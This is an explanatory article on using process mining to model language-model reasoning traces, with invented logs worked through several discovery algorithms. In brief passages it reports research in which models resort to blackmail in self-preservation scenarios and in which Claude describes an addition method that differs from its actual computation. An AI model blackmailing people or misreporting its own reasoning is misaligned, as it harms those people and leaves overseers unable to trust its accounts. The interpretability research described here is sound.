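# Process mining of language-model reasoning traces: can it recover how a model reasons?

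## Reasoning traces, process mining and what "procedure" can mean

Process mining is a family of methods for working out how a process runs from the records it leaves. Research on it began in the late 1990s, and companies use it mostly on routine operations such as purchasing, billing and claims. Since 2025, a few research groups have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given a hard question, a model often writes out some reasoning before it answers. If someone asks it the same question a hundred times and labels the steps in each piece of reasoning, the result looks much like a log of clerks repeating an office procedure. A mining algorithm can use the labeled steps to draw a diagram of the procedure, but it is much less clear whether the diagram describes how the model reasons or only how it writes.

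### Why one reasoning trace is weak evidence

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes on the way to its answer. On an arithmetic problem, the trace might restate the question, set out a plan, do a calculation, check it and then give the result. The model writes the trace, like any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, which means picking it at random according to those probabilities. An early pick changes the text on which all later picks depend, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge after a sentence and stay different to the end, and only one of them might check its arithmetic.

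A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is in the pick. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, and every run ought to come out the same. In practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the open model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different completions, and the most common of them turned up only 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The cause lies in the server, which processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers up, the order affects the rounding, and a tiny difference in rounding can be enough to change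 which token comes out on top. When the researchers swapped in software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. (The model's reasoning mode was off in this test, but the same machinery produces reasoning text.)

A reasoning trace is one draw from a distribution, and in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that studying a single draw is inadequate for understanding what drives a model's decisions. In one case, they asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview a job candidate, ran each version of the prompt 100 times, and kept eight prompts on which the answer varied. On those eight, the model said yes 46% of the time on average. A single trace from one of these prompts would contain a case for or against the candidate, with no hint that the next run might well go the other way. The prompts were picked for their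 variability, so the near-even split is not typical of the model. But a reader can't tell from one trace whether the answer varies on that prompt, so the trace can show that a model sometimes does something but gives almost no evidence of how often.

### Process mining, by way of an insurance claim

Process mining starts from records of events. When a customer files an insurance claim, an employee checks it and the insurer pays, a database records each event with the claim number, what happened and the time. The claim is the *case*, meaning one execution of the process, and step labels such as "file" and "pay" are *activities*. The activities of one case, in order, form a *trace*, and a collection of traces is an *event log*. Cases with the same sequence of activities share a *variant*. A reasoning trace is text, so it becomes a trace in this narrower sense only after someone has split it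 into steps and labelled them.

Now suppose the checking consists of two jobs, a policy check and a damage inspection, and a fast track skips both. Of 16 claims, 10 go through the policy check and then the inspection, 5 go through them in the reverse order, and 1 takes the fast track. The numbers come from a teaching example in van der Aalst's *Foundations of Process Discovery*, which uses letters instead of claims.

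The simplest model of this log is a *directly-follows graph*. It has a node for each activity and an arrow wherever one activity came immediately after another, labelled with the number of times this happened. Here the arrow from the policy check to the inspection has a count of 10, and the arrow back has a count of 5. These arrows form a loop, so the graph allows a claim to alternate between the two activities forever. It also allows a claim to go straight from the policy check to payment with no inspection. Neither happened in any of the 16 cases.

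A *Petri net* avoids this by using tokens, which sit in "places" and work like permits. Filing the claim produces two tokens, one that permits the policy check and one that permits the inspection. Each job uses up its token and produces a new one, and payment requires both new tokens. The jobs can therefore happen in either order or at the same time, but neither can happen twice or be skipped on its own. The fast track uses up both original tokens and produces the two that payment requires. This net allows only the three recorded variants.

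A *process tree* expresses the same thing by nesting four kinds of operator (sequence, choice, parallel and loop). The claims process is a sequence of file, then a choice between the fast track and the two jobs in parallel, then pay.

Building any of these models from a log is called *process discovery*. The resulting model is scored from 0 to 1 on two measures. *Fitness* is how much of the recorded behaviour the model can reproduce, and *precision* is how little it allows beyond what the log contains. All three models of the claims log have perfect fitness, but the directly-follows graph has lower precision. A *flower model* allows almost any activities in almost any order, so it fits nearly every log but is too permissive to describe any of them. A precision of 1 is not necessarily good either, because a log holds only examples and is likely to be incomplete, as van der Aalst and Carmona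 (2022) stress in *Process Mining Handbook*. A path missing from the log may be perfectly normal.

### An invented log of reasoning

The table below applies the same ideas to a language model. It is an invented log of 100 reasoning traces that a model might write for one arithmetic prompt, and it is small enough to check by hand. The five activities are Read (R), Plan (P), Compute (C), Verify (V) and Answer (A).

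| Variant | What happens | Traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPCVA | one calculation, checked | 50 |
| RPCA | one calculation, unchecked | 25 |
| RPCVCVA | calculation, check, second calculation, second check | 20 |
| RA | answer straight after reading | 4 |
| RPVCA | a check before any calculation | 1 |

Verification occurs in 71 of the traces, so someone who drew a single trace at random from this log would have a 29% chance of concluding that the model does not check its work.

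The directly-follows graph, with the main path on the top line and the remaining arrows below it, is this:

```
start -100-> R -96-> P -95-> C -90-> V -70-> A -100-> end

R -4-> A      P -1-> V      C -26-> A      V -21-> C
```

The count from C to V is 90 because the 50 RPCVA traces contribute one pair each and the 20 RPCVCVA traces contribute two each. The 21 pairs from V to C come from those 20 traces and the single RPVCA trace.

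There is a trade-off between fitness and precision even here. A process model that allowed only RPCVA would have perfect precision but would fully reproduce only half of the 100 traces. If it also allowed RPCA and RPCVCVA, it would reproduce 95. (The usual fitness measures also give partial credit for traces that nearly match a permitted path.) The directly-follows graph reproduces all 100, but it also allows RPVA, in which the language model plans, verifies and answers without calculating anything.

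### Who brought the two fields together

In *Configuring Large Reasoning Models Using Process Mining*, a 2025 workshop paper, Berti, Kourani and colleagues (2026) started from the text of several models' reasoning traces. They had another language model label each step by its kind, such as deduction or hypothesis generation, and by whether it helped the reasoning. They released their event log, *PMLRM-Bench* (2025), in May of that year. Its timestamps are synthetic and only record the order of the steps.

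Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, studied a different kind of record, the log of an agent's tool calls. An agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, such as a calculator or a search engine. The researchers gave a small team of calculator agents the same formula 290 times and applied the heuristics miner, a standard discovery algorithm, to the resulting log.

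From October 2025, a group centred on Pusan National University took up reasoning text again. In *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) labelled the steps of mathematical solutions using a list of 20 activities, and rewarded a model in training when its sequence of steps resembled a stronger model's. *Automata from Agent Traces*, by Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), appeared in August 2026 and is the broadest study of agents. It built directly-follows models from twelve public datasets of agent runs.

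How to interpret a result depends on the kind of record it is based on. An entry in a tool-call log records an event outside the model, such as a calculator running, but a sentence such as "let me double-check that" shows only that the model wrote it.

### Three things "the model's actual procedure" may mean

"Procedure" can mean **the usual order of steps in the text**. In the invented log, this is read, plan, compute, verify, answer, which is both the most frequent variant and the path marked by the thickest arrows. Process discovery is designed to find this kind of order, and success is easy to define. The process model should be compact and fit new traces from the same prompt without accepting every possible sequence.

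**The full probability distribution over such orders** is a more detailed meaning of "procedure". It includes how often each variant occurs, which variants are rare, and which never occur. A directly-follows graph does not contain this information, even if it is built from more traces. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026) treats the graph as a mathematical map from distributions to tables of adjacent pairs and works out which differences between distributions the map erases.

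The invented log illustrates the loss. If we replace 20 of the RPCA traces and all 20 of the RPCVCVA traces with 20 more of RPCVA and 20 of a new variant, RPCVCA, the log has 70 RPCVA, 20 RPCVCA, 5 RPCA, 4 RA and 1 RPVCA. Every count in the directly-follows graph stays the same. Yet the model always checked a second calculation before answering in the original log, and never does in the altered one. An algorithm that takes only the graph as input therefore cannot determine whether a model checks its corrections, and neither can a person reading the graph.

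Van der Aalst explains this with a first-order Markov model, in which the next step depends only on the last one. Converting the counts into probabilities gives RPCVCVA about 10%, half its real share of the log, and gives RPCVCA, which never occurs in the original log, nearly 4%. Counting whole variants instead of pairs avoids the problem but requires many more traces. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that they recover the directly-follows model of the runs they observed and "not the generating automaton", the machine that produced those runs. They cite a 1967 result that nobody can, in general, identify such a machine from positive examples alone, meaning runs that did happen, without information about which runs are impossible.

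**The internal computation that causes the answer.** Even a perfect account of the distribution would describe only labels on text. The operations of the neural network that produced the text may look nothing like it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It found parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

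That description came after the answer, so it is not strictly a reasoning trace. But if a thousand such explanations were turned into an event log, a miner would very likely return a process model of longhand addition: add the units, carry, add the tens. Its fitness and precision could both be close to 1, and it would still misdescribe how the language model adds. A good process model of the usual order of steps therefore does not establish anything about the language model's computation.

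A language model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes the next one, so a written step can affect the answer. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three things that usually vary together: the content of the written steps, the path of the network's hidden states, and the amount of extra computation that a longer text allows. Wang argues that the hidden states are the best default object of study, but grants that the written steps can be central where a system forces the answer to depend on them, for example by handing them to an external solver. This seems a reasonable reading of the field, since few experiments vary one of the three while holding the others fixed. For process mining, it means that how closely the text reflects the computation depends on the task, and that a mined diagram doesn't measure this.

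The arrows in such a diagram are especially easy to misread as dependencies. An arrow from Verify to Answer records only that the Answer label often came straight after the Verify label. *TraceCompiler* (2026), a paper on turning agent runs into fixed workflows, points out, crediting earlier work, that such a relation need not imply a dependency. In scenarios where models resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that set out a plan had noticeably more. They found this difference by removing the sentences and sampling the rest of the trace again, and the order of the sentences would not have shown it.

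## Turning sampled text into an event log

An analyst has to turn sampled text into an event log before a mining algorithm can use it. This involves a series of choices, which can lead to quite different process models from the same text.

### Which prompts to sample, and how often

If an analyst draws 1,000 samples from a model on one problem, every difference between the traces is due to random sampling. The log can show how the model varies on that problem, including how often it skips a check, but it contains no information about other problems. Fournier and colleagues' log of 290 agent runs on a single formula has this design.

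In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) chose breadth instead, collecting one response from each of 15 models to each of 100 olympiad-level problems. They labelled all 410,991 sentences in these responses using their ThinkARM framework. A log like this can show what a model tends to do on hard mathematics problems and how it differs from other models.

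An event log with only one trace per problem can't separate variation between problems from variation between samples. Suppose half of a model's traces contain a check. The model might check its work half the time on every problem, or it might always check on half of the problems and never on the rest. A second sample of each problem is enough to distinguish these cases. In the first case, about half of the problems would have a check in only one of their two traces. In the second case, none would. More generally, if *p*ᵢ is the chance of a check on problem *i*, single samples can estimate only the average of the *p*ᵢ, while the covariance between paired samples estimates their variance. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aware Proxy Reward Model using Process Mining*, drew eight responses per problem to compute TACReward, their training reward based on the order of steps. Those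 responses would also allow this comparison.

The choice of problems matters too. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode spent 10.5% of its tokens on sentences labelled Verify on the olympiad problems, but 55.9% on 50 grade-school word problems. DeepSeek-R1's share fell slightly, from 10.2% on the olympiad problems to 8.2% on the word problems. The two models look similar on the hard problems and very different on the easy ones, so a figure for how much a model checks its work means little without the problem set.

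The wording of the prompt can add or remove events. Lee and colleagues generated reasoning with a prompt that allowed only step-by-step reasoning in the thinking section and banned "filler text". "Hmm" and "Wait" are presumably filler, but ThinkARM counts them as events with their own label, Monitor. A model that followed the prompt would produce a log with hardly any Monitor events because of the instruction, not because of the model's habits.

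### What counts as a case

The natural case is one sampled response. The *PMLRM-Bench* log leaves the choice open because it is *object-centric*, meaning that an event can belong to several objects at once, here the model, the question and the answer. Grouping events by answer gives one trace per response. Grouping them by question would pool the steps of every model that attempted it, and grouping them by model would join answers to unrelated questions. Either of these would create arrows from a step in one response to a step in another, which correspond to nothing that any model wrote.

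The analyst also has to decide where the response stops. A reasoning model writes a thinking section and then an answer for the user, and the answer often goes through the solution again. Li and colleagues include both parts where they can. This makes sense for measuring how a model divides up its output, but a mining algorithm might draw an arrow from Answer back to Implement even though the model was only presenting its result, not reconsidering it.

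### Where one step ends

*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a predecessor of ThinkARM, labelled 38 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to SAT mathematics questions twice, by paragraph and by sentence. The solutions contained 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences, so an average case has about 24 events if each step is a paragraph and 81 if each step is a sentence.

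The labels at the two levels can also differ. Several paragraphs may all serve to verify an answer, while the sentences inside them plan the verification or do arithmetic for it. The researchers call this "Plan during Verify". A log of sentences alone would contain Plan and Implement, just as for a first attempt at the problem, and would not show that these steps were part of a check, so the researchers kept both levels. ThinkARM keeps only the sentences, which makes it easier to compare many models.

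TACReward treats each non-empty line as a step, so the number of events depends on formatting. The same derivation counts as one event if written on one line and five if spread over five lines.

Splitting a response into small steps produces long traces. The ThinkARM responses average 274 sentences, and two traces of that length will almost never have the same sequence of labels, so counting variants is pointless. An analyst can shorten the traces by merging neighbouring sentences with the same label, so that ten consecutive Implement sentences become one event, but the log then no longer shows how long the model kept calculating.

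### Four ways to label a step

| Scheme | What counts as a step | Labels | Who or what assigns them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *PMLRM-Bench* | a step extracted from the raw output | 10 types of reasoning, each with one of 3 effects | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| TACReward | a non-empty line | 20 mathematical activities | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| ThinkARM | a sentence | 8 episodes | GPT-5 |
| Clustered states | a stretch of text between markers | 5 groups | a clustering algorithm; people name the groups |

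Berti and colleagues designed the PMLRM-Bench labels for questions about process mining, where a model might have to explain an anomaly or judge whether a process is fair. The ten types are pattern recognition, hypothesis generation, validation, backtracking, and deductive, inductive, abductive (inferring an explanation), counterfactual, heuristic and ethical reasoning. Each activity name joins a type to an effect, which can be positive, indifferent or negative, so a log can contain up to 30 distinct activities. The effect is a judgement of quality, which helps locate where the reasoning goes wrong, but two traces with the same sequence of types count as different variants if one of them includes a mistake.

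In a case study, Berti and colleagues tried to encourage or discourage particular types of reasoning in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They did this by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions it receives before any question. Encouraging hypothesis generation raised its benchmark score from 36.9 to 37.1, and discouraging it hurt performance on tasks that depend on hypotheses. Changes to ethical reasoning had mixed results. The 0.2-point gain could easily be due to chance in the sampling, so this is weak evidence that the labels identify something that affects performance.

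The TACReward list is specific to mathematics, with entries such as Change of Variable and Evaluate Limit or Integral. It separates Check Validity, Verify With Example and Recheck Original Question, which would usually all be Verify in ThinkARM. A longer list preserves more distinctions but creates more opportunities for labelling errors. For example, a line that uses the quadratic formula could go under Apply Known Formula or Apply Theorem. The labelling prompt forbids new activities, so every line gets one of the 20 labels even if none fits.

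ThinkARM's labels come from research on mathematics education. In a 1985 book, Alan Schoenfeld analysed hundreds of hours of tape of people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and divided their work into episodes called Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. Monitor was added later for remarks like "Let me think", and Li and colleagues added Answer. The label depends on a sentence's function, and vocabulary can be a poor guide to that. Their guidebook for annotators includes "Therefore" in examples under four labels. For example, "Therefore, the answer is correct" is Verify, and "Therefore, the answer is 24" is Answer.

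In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) group reasoning steps without a preset list of categories. They reduce the network's internal vectors for the tokens in each step to 64 numbers, and an algorithm groups steps with similar numbers. They then read the steps in each group and name it, for example "problem framing" or "answer synthesis". The method requires access to a model's internals and still involves human judgement, since the researchers chose to have five groups. The same is true of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which finds categories of sentence with a small neural network whose size sets the maximum number of categories.

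The way the 64 numbers are computed gives another reason to doubt that Yu and colleagues' groups reflect what the steps do. The numbers are the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over the trace, *G*ₜ = *G*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜᵀ*X*ₜ, where the rows of *X*ₜ are the vectors for step *t*. Adding a matrix of the form *X*ᵀ*X* can never lower an eigenvalue, so all 64 numbers rise or stay level as the trace goes on. Two steps may therefore land in the same group just because they come equally late. Yu and colleagues cite each group's typical position in the trace to support its name, but the accumulating matrix would tend to produce typical positions anyway.

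### One passage under two schemes

The passage below is invented, and so are the labels, which follow the published definitions as closely as possible.

| Sentence | ThinkARM | *PMLRM-Bench* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question asks for 15% of 80. | Read | (no suitable type) |
| 15% means 15 out of every 100, so multiplying by 0.15 will give the result. | Analyze | Deductive, positive |
| 0.15 × 80 = 14. | Implement | Deductive, negative |
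| Wait. | Monitor | (no suitable type) |
| Let me double-check: 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, which makes 12, not 14. | Verify | Validation, positive |
| So the answer is 12. | Answer | Deductive, positive |

The ThinkARM trace has six events, each a different activity, so its directly-follows graph is a straight line. The PMLRM-Bench trace has four events but only three activities. It returns to "Deductive, positive" at the end, so its graph contains a loop.

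If the model had got the multiplication right and the check had confirmed it, the ThinkARM trace would be the same, but in the PMLRM-Bench trace "Deductive, negative" would become "Deductive, positive". An analyst would therefore need PMLRM-Bench's effect labels to find out whether checks ever catch errors, but might prefer ThinkARM's simpler sequence to find out whether the model checks at all. The fifth sentence's label is also debatable, because the sentence both verifies a step and revises an error. A labeller could reasonably call it backtracking, which would change the log again.

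### Order without a clock

Process-mining software is designed to read a time for each event, but reasoning text has none. PMLRM-Bench adds synthetic timestamps, while Lee and colleagues number the steps. (An example log in their paper shows clock times down to the millisecond, but their labelling prompt specifies only step numbers.) A directly-follows graph uses only the order of events, but any waiting times the software calculates from synthetic timestamps are meaningless.

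Text also can't show two activities overlapping. If a company's log records a policy check from 9:00 to 11:00 and an inspection from 10:00 to 12:00, the two ran in parallel. A language model writes one token after another, so a miner can infer that two steps are independent only if they appear in one order in some traces and the reverse order in others. Token counts can partly stand in for duration. Li and colleagues divide each response into 25 equal parts by token position, which lets them compare where in a trace each label tends to occur.

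### How accurate the labels are

To test ThinkARM's labels, Li and colleagues labelled 7,067 sentences by hand, all from responses to nine of their problems, and had four language models label the same sentences. GPT-5 did best and matched the human label 86.3% of the time. (The published table of its errors adds up to 7,799 sentences, and 86.3% is the accuracy on that larger number.) Its kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.83. The formula is

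κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label. Here *p*ₑ works out at about 0.20, so GPT-5 achieved 83% of the possible improvement over chance.

Berti and colleagues used several language models as judges to check their classification and found over 82% agreement. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with human labels, because models that make the same mistake will agree with each other.

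Written definitions seem to help a good deal. In the earlier SAT study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched 59.5% of the human sentence labels with a bare prompt and 67.6% with a guidebook. For paragraphs, agreement rose from 44.4% to 74.0%.

If 86% of labels are correct, a much smaller share of traces will have every label correct. If errors were independent, an eight-step trace would have a 0.86⁸, or about 30%, chance of being labeled without error. A trace of 274 sentences, the ThinkARM average, would have about 38 wrong labels, and almost no trace of that length would be free of errors.

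Real errors are unlikely to be independent. GPT-5 labelled 95% of Implement sentences correctly but only 73% of Analyze sentences, so a trace with a lot of analysis will have more wrong labels than one that is mostly calculation. Its most common mistake, labelling an Analyze sentence as Implement, accounts for 225 of its 1,066 errors. Errors may also spread within a trace, because ThinkARM gives the labeller its own earlier labels as context for the next batch of sentences. Since the same model labels every trace, it will probably mislabel a stock phrase in the same way each time.

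When errors cluster in some traces, more than 30% of the eight-step traces will usually be entirely correct, and the rest will contain more errors than the average suggests. Errors that recur in the same place are a bigger problem for mining, because more samples won't average them out and in the log they look like regular behavior of the model that wrote the text.

Good overall accuracy can also hide a large error on the label an analyst cares about. GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on the ThinkARM test, almost the same as GPT-5. Human annotators labelled 1,148 of the sentences Verify, while GPT-5 used that label 1,249 times and GPT-4.1 used it 855 times. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the labeller would make the models being studied appear to check their work 46% more often. For a question about one activity, the error table for that activity is more useful than the kappa.

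Logs of agents' tool calls avoid most of these problems, because the software records the time of each call and the name of the tool, which serves as the label. These labels can still be too coarse, since an agent that did everything through a single command-line tool would leave a log with only one activity. Researchers also have to interpret text again if they include what the agent writes. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats each session with an agent as a case and the messages as events. An agent may ask for a "reservation code", a "booking reference" or a "confirmation number", and the method has to map all of these to the same activity before mining the log.

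### When the developer hides the reasoning

For many of the strongest models, outsiders have no reasoning trace to label. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation as of late November 2026, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but by default Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field. These models may refuse if asked to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. OpenAI, whose documentation from the same period recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, doesn't return the reasoning text either. Developers can see how many tokens the reasoning used and can request a summary, as a user notes in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The same thread confirms that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do give full access to the reasoning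 text.

A log built from summaries is partly a record of how the summarising model writes. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names the Euclidean algorithm, gives three lines of division and states the result, but includes no check. An analyst with only the summary can't tell whether the original reasoning had no check or the summarising model left it out.

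Final answers are even less informative. For three closed reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, o1-mini and o3-mini), Li and colleagues could label only the visible response. Explore made up less than 1% of its tokens, compared with 9% to 14% for the open reasoning models, whose thinking they could read. Verify made up 4% to 7%, compared with 9% to 12%. Models that don't reason before answering had similar figures. A process map mined from o3-mini's responses would show it working straight through to its answer and rarely trying an alternative, but any exploring it did would have been in the text that OpenAI withheld.

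## How the heuristics miner and the inductive miner build a model

Once reasoning traces are in an event log, a mining algorithm turns them into a diagram. The invented log from the first section contains RPCVA 50 times, RPCA 25, RPCVCVA 20, RA 4 and RPVCA once. A reader can see from these counts that the language model usually checks its calculation, sometimes calculates again after a check, and always checks the second calculation. None of the algorithms described here recovers all three patterns.

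The alpha miner, now over twenty years old, was the first algorithm that could discover parallel activities. It takes the directly-follows graph, ignores the counts, and classifies each pair of activities by which one directly follows the other. If only one order occurs, the activities are in sequence. If both occur, they are parallel, and if neither occurs, they have no direct connection. According to *Discovering Directly-Follows Complete Petri Nets From Event Data*, the alpha miner returns the correct model for a certain class of Petri nets without short loops, provided that the log contains every directly-follows pair, but its results outside that class are unpredictable. Because it ignores counts, a few odd traces can make the model badly wrong. In the example log, Plan comes directly after Read 96 times and Answer comes directly after Read 4 times. Plan and Answer are never neighbours,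 so the alpha miner treats them as alternatives, and Read produces a token that either Plan or Answer can use. Once Plan has used it, Answer can never happen, so the only trace this Petri net can complete is RA.

### The heuristics miner scores each arrow

Van der Aalst, in *Process Discovery from Event Data*, lists heuristic mining among the early approaches that could cope with noise and rare behaviour. The version that Weijters, van der Aalst and Alves de Medeiros describe in *Process Mining with the HeuristicsMiner Algorithm* (2006) does this by using the counts. Write *ab* for the number of times that activity *b* comes directly after activity *a*. The dependency measure is

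dependency(*a* → *b*) = (*ab* − *ba*) / (*ab* + *ba* + 1).

The value ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that *b* often comes straight after *a* and the reverse rarely happens. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps the value lower when there are few observations. If a pair occurs in one order only, one occurrence gives a value of 0.5, and 99 occurrences give 0.99.

| Arrow | Forward | Backward | Dependency |
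| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R → P | 96 | 0 | 96/97 = 0.99 |
| P → C | 95 | 0 | 95/96 = 0.99 |
| V → A | 70 | 0 | 70/71 = 0.99 |
| C → A | 26 | 0 | 26/27 = 0.96 |
| R → A | 4 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| C → V | 90 | 21 | 69/112 = 0.62 |
| P → V | 1 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The score for C → V is a problem. This is one of the busiest arrows in the log, but the language model sometimes goes back from checking to calculating, and those 21 returns count against it. On this measure alone, a threshold of 0.9 would delete both arrows between Compute and Verify. Weijters and colleagues therefore score two-step loops separately. If *aba* is the number of times that *a*, *b* and *a* occur in a row, the measure is

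loop(*a*, *b*) = (*aba* + *bab*) / (*aba* + *bab* + 1).

Each RPCVCVA trace contains CVC once and VCV once, so the 20 traces give 40/41, or 0.98. The cycle passes the threshold easily, and the miner keeps both arrows. (A third measure, *aa*/(*aa* + 1), covers an activity that directly follows itself. This never happens in the example log, but it happens constantly in a log with one event per sentence.)

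At a threshold of 0.9, the result is this graph, with the main path on the top line:

```
start -> R -> P -> C -> V -> A -> end

V -> C      C -> A
```

If each activity leads to just one of its successors, the graph reproduces 95 of the 100 traces. It can't reproduce RPVCA, which looks like an accident, or the four RA traces, which may not be accidental. An analyst who used this graph to check whether the language model ever answers without written work would conclude that it doesn't. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would restore the arrow from Read to Answer and still leave out the one from Plan to Verify, but the analyst would need a reason to try it.

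The graph also allows RPCVCA, in which the second calculation goes unchecked. The loop measure detects that Compute and Verify alternate but not where the alternation stops. In the altered log from the first section, the language model never checks a second calculation. That log has the same directly-follows counts and a loop score of 20/21, or 0.95, so the heuristics miner draws the same graph for it.

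The dependency measure also depends on the number of traces, even when the proportions of the variants stay the same. Suppose the analyst samples 1,000 traces instead of 100 and every variant appears ten times as often. The arrow from Read to Answer now scores 40/41, or 0.98, and the arrow from Plan to Verify scores 10/11, or 0.91. If a threshold on this measure is the only filter, both arrows return to the graph, although the language model's behavior hasn't changed. Two graphs mined at the same threshold are therefore hard to compare unless their logs are about the same size.

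The graph does not yet show whether an activity with two outgoing arrows leads to one successor or to both in parallel. Heuristic miners determine this by counting which activities come before and after it in the traces. Heuristic miners cannot guarantee a *block-structured* model, which is one made of nested parts that each have one entry and one exit (*Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity*, 2021). The inductive miner starts from block structure.

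### The inductive miner splits the log

*Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs* (Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst, 2013) presents an algorithm that works from the top down instead of scoring arrows one at a time. It looks for a *cut*, a division of all the activities into groups so that the arrows between the groups match one of the four process-tree operators. The matching operator becomes the root of the tree. The algorithm then splits the log into one smaller log per group and repeats the search on each.

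In the insurance claims from the first section, filing always comes first and payment always comes last, so the first cut is a sequence of three groups: filing, then the policy check, inspection and fast track together, then payment. In the smaller log, or *sublog*, for the middle group, no arrow connects the fast track to the policy check or the inspection, so the next cut is a choice between the fast track and the other two. The policy check and inspection occur in both orders, so the last cut is parallel. Each group now has a single activity, so the tree is complete.

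The 2013 algorithm tries the cuts in this order:

| Cut | Arrows between the groups | How the algorithm splits a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | There are none. | The whole trace goes to the group that contains its activities. |
| Sequence | Paths lead from every earlier group to every later one, and none lead back. | It cuts the trace wherever one group gives way to the next. |
| Parallel | Every activity has arrows to and from every activity in the other groups. Each group has an activity that can start a trace and one that can end a trace. | It copies out each group's events separately and keeps their order. |
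| Loop | One group, the body, contains every activity that can start or end a trace. The other groups, the redo parts, connect only to the body. They are entered from its end activities and return to its start activities. | It cuts the trace into passes through the body and passes through a redo part. |

In a loop cut, any activity in a redo part that has an arrow from the body must also have one from every end activity of the body. Likewise, if it has an arrow back to any start activity of the body, it must have one to every start activity.

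If no cut matches, the algorithm falls back on a flower model for the activities in that sublog. This model is a loop whose body is a *silent step* (one that leaves no event in the log) and whose redo parts are the activities.

### What the inductive miner makes of the example log

For simplicity, we first set aside the four RA traces. In the other 96, no arrow leads back to Read or Plan and none leads from Answer to another activity, but arrows run both ways between Compute and Verify. The first cut therefore splits the activities into a sequence of four groups: Read, Plan, Compute and Verify together, and Answer. Read, Plan and Answer each occur once per trace, so they need no further cuts. The sublog for Compute and Verify contains CV 50 times, C 25 times, CVCV 20 times and VC once.

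The arrows between Compute and Verify rule out a choice, and because they run in both directions, they also rule out a sequence. For a parallel cut, each activity must start at least one trace and end at least one. Compute starts 95 of these 96 short traces and ends 26. Verify ends the other 70 and starts one, the VC that comes from RPVCA. Because the 2013 algorithm ignores frequencies, that one trace is enough to make Compute and Verify look parallel.

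The algorithm now splits the sublog again. Compute's part contains C and CC, and Verify's contains V, VV and an empty trace from the responses that were never checked. Each part has only one activity, which can't be divided into groups, and that activity doesn't occur exactly once in every trace. The algorithm therefore returns a small flower model for each part. The resulting tree allows any number of Computes in parallel with any number of Verifies.

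If we delete RPVCA, Verify no longer starts any of the short traces, so the parallel cut fails. The loop cut also fails, because the loop body must contain every activity that can start or end a trace. Compute starts all of the short traces and Verify ends most of them, so both belong in the body and no activity is left for the redo part. Since no cut applies, the algorithm returns a flower model of Compute and Verify.

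The diagram with two parallel branches and the diagram with a flower allow exactly the same traces, though they look different, because mixing any number of Computes freely with any number of Verifies can produce every possible sequence of the two. Both diagrams allow RPVVVA, for example, in which the language model verifies three times and never computes.

Putting the four RA traces back makes the model worse. Each adds an empty trace to the sublog for Plan and another to the sublog for Compute and Verify. The published pseudocode does not search for a cut in a sublog that contains an empty trace, so it returns a flower model for both. The tree is now Read, then any number of Plans, then any mixture of Compute and Verify, then Answer. It reproduces all 100 traces, but it is more permissive than the directly-follows graph the algorithm started from, which does not allow Plan to repeat or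 Answer to come straight after Plan.

Process trees can describe this log much better than that. Consider a choice between one Compute and a loop that repeats "Compute, then Verify" one or more times. In the usual notation, with × for choice, → for sequence, ⟲ for a loop and τ for a silent step, it is

×(C, ⟲(→(C, V), τ)).

This tree reproduces C, CV and CVCV and rules out an unchecked second calculation. The 2013 algorithm can't find this tree because it contains Compute twice and has a silent redo part.

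Changing the labels can let the inductive miner find such a loop. Suppose a log contains only RPCVA and RPCVMCVA, where M is ThinkARM's Monitor label and marks a remark such as "Wait" between the two rounds. The middle sublog contains CV and CVMCV. Compute starts each round, Verify ends it, and Monitor is the redo part, so the loop cut succeeds. The tree then correctly requires a check after every calculation. If the labelling scheme has no Monitor label, the same text yields CV and CVCV, and the algorithm returns a flower model. Even with the label, a single RPCA trace would make the loop cut fail, because Compute would become an end activity and no arrow leads from Compute to Monitor.

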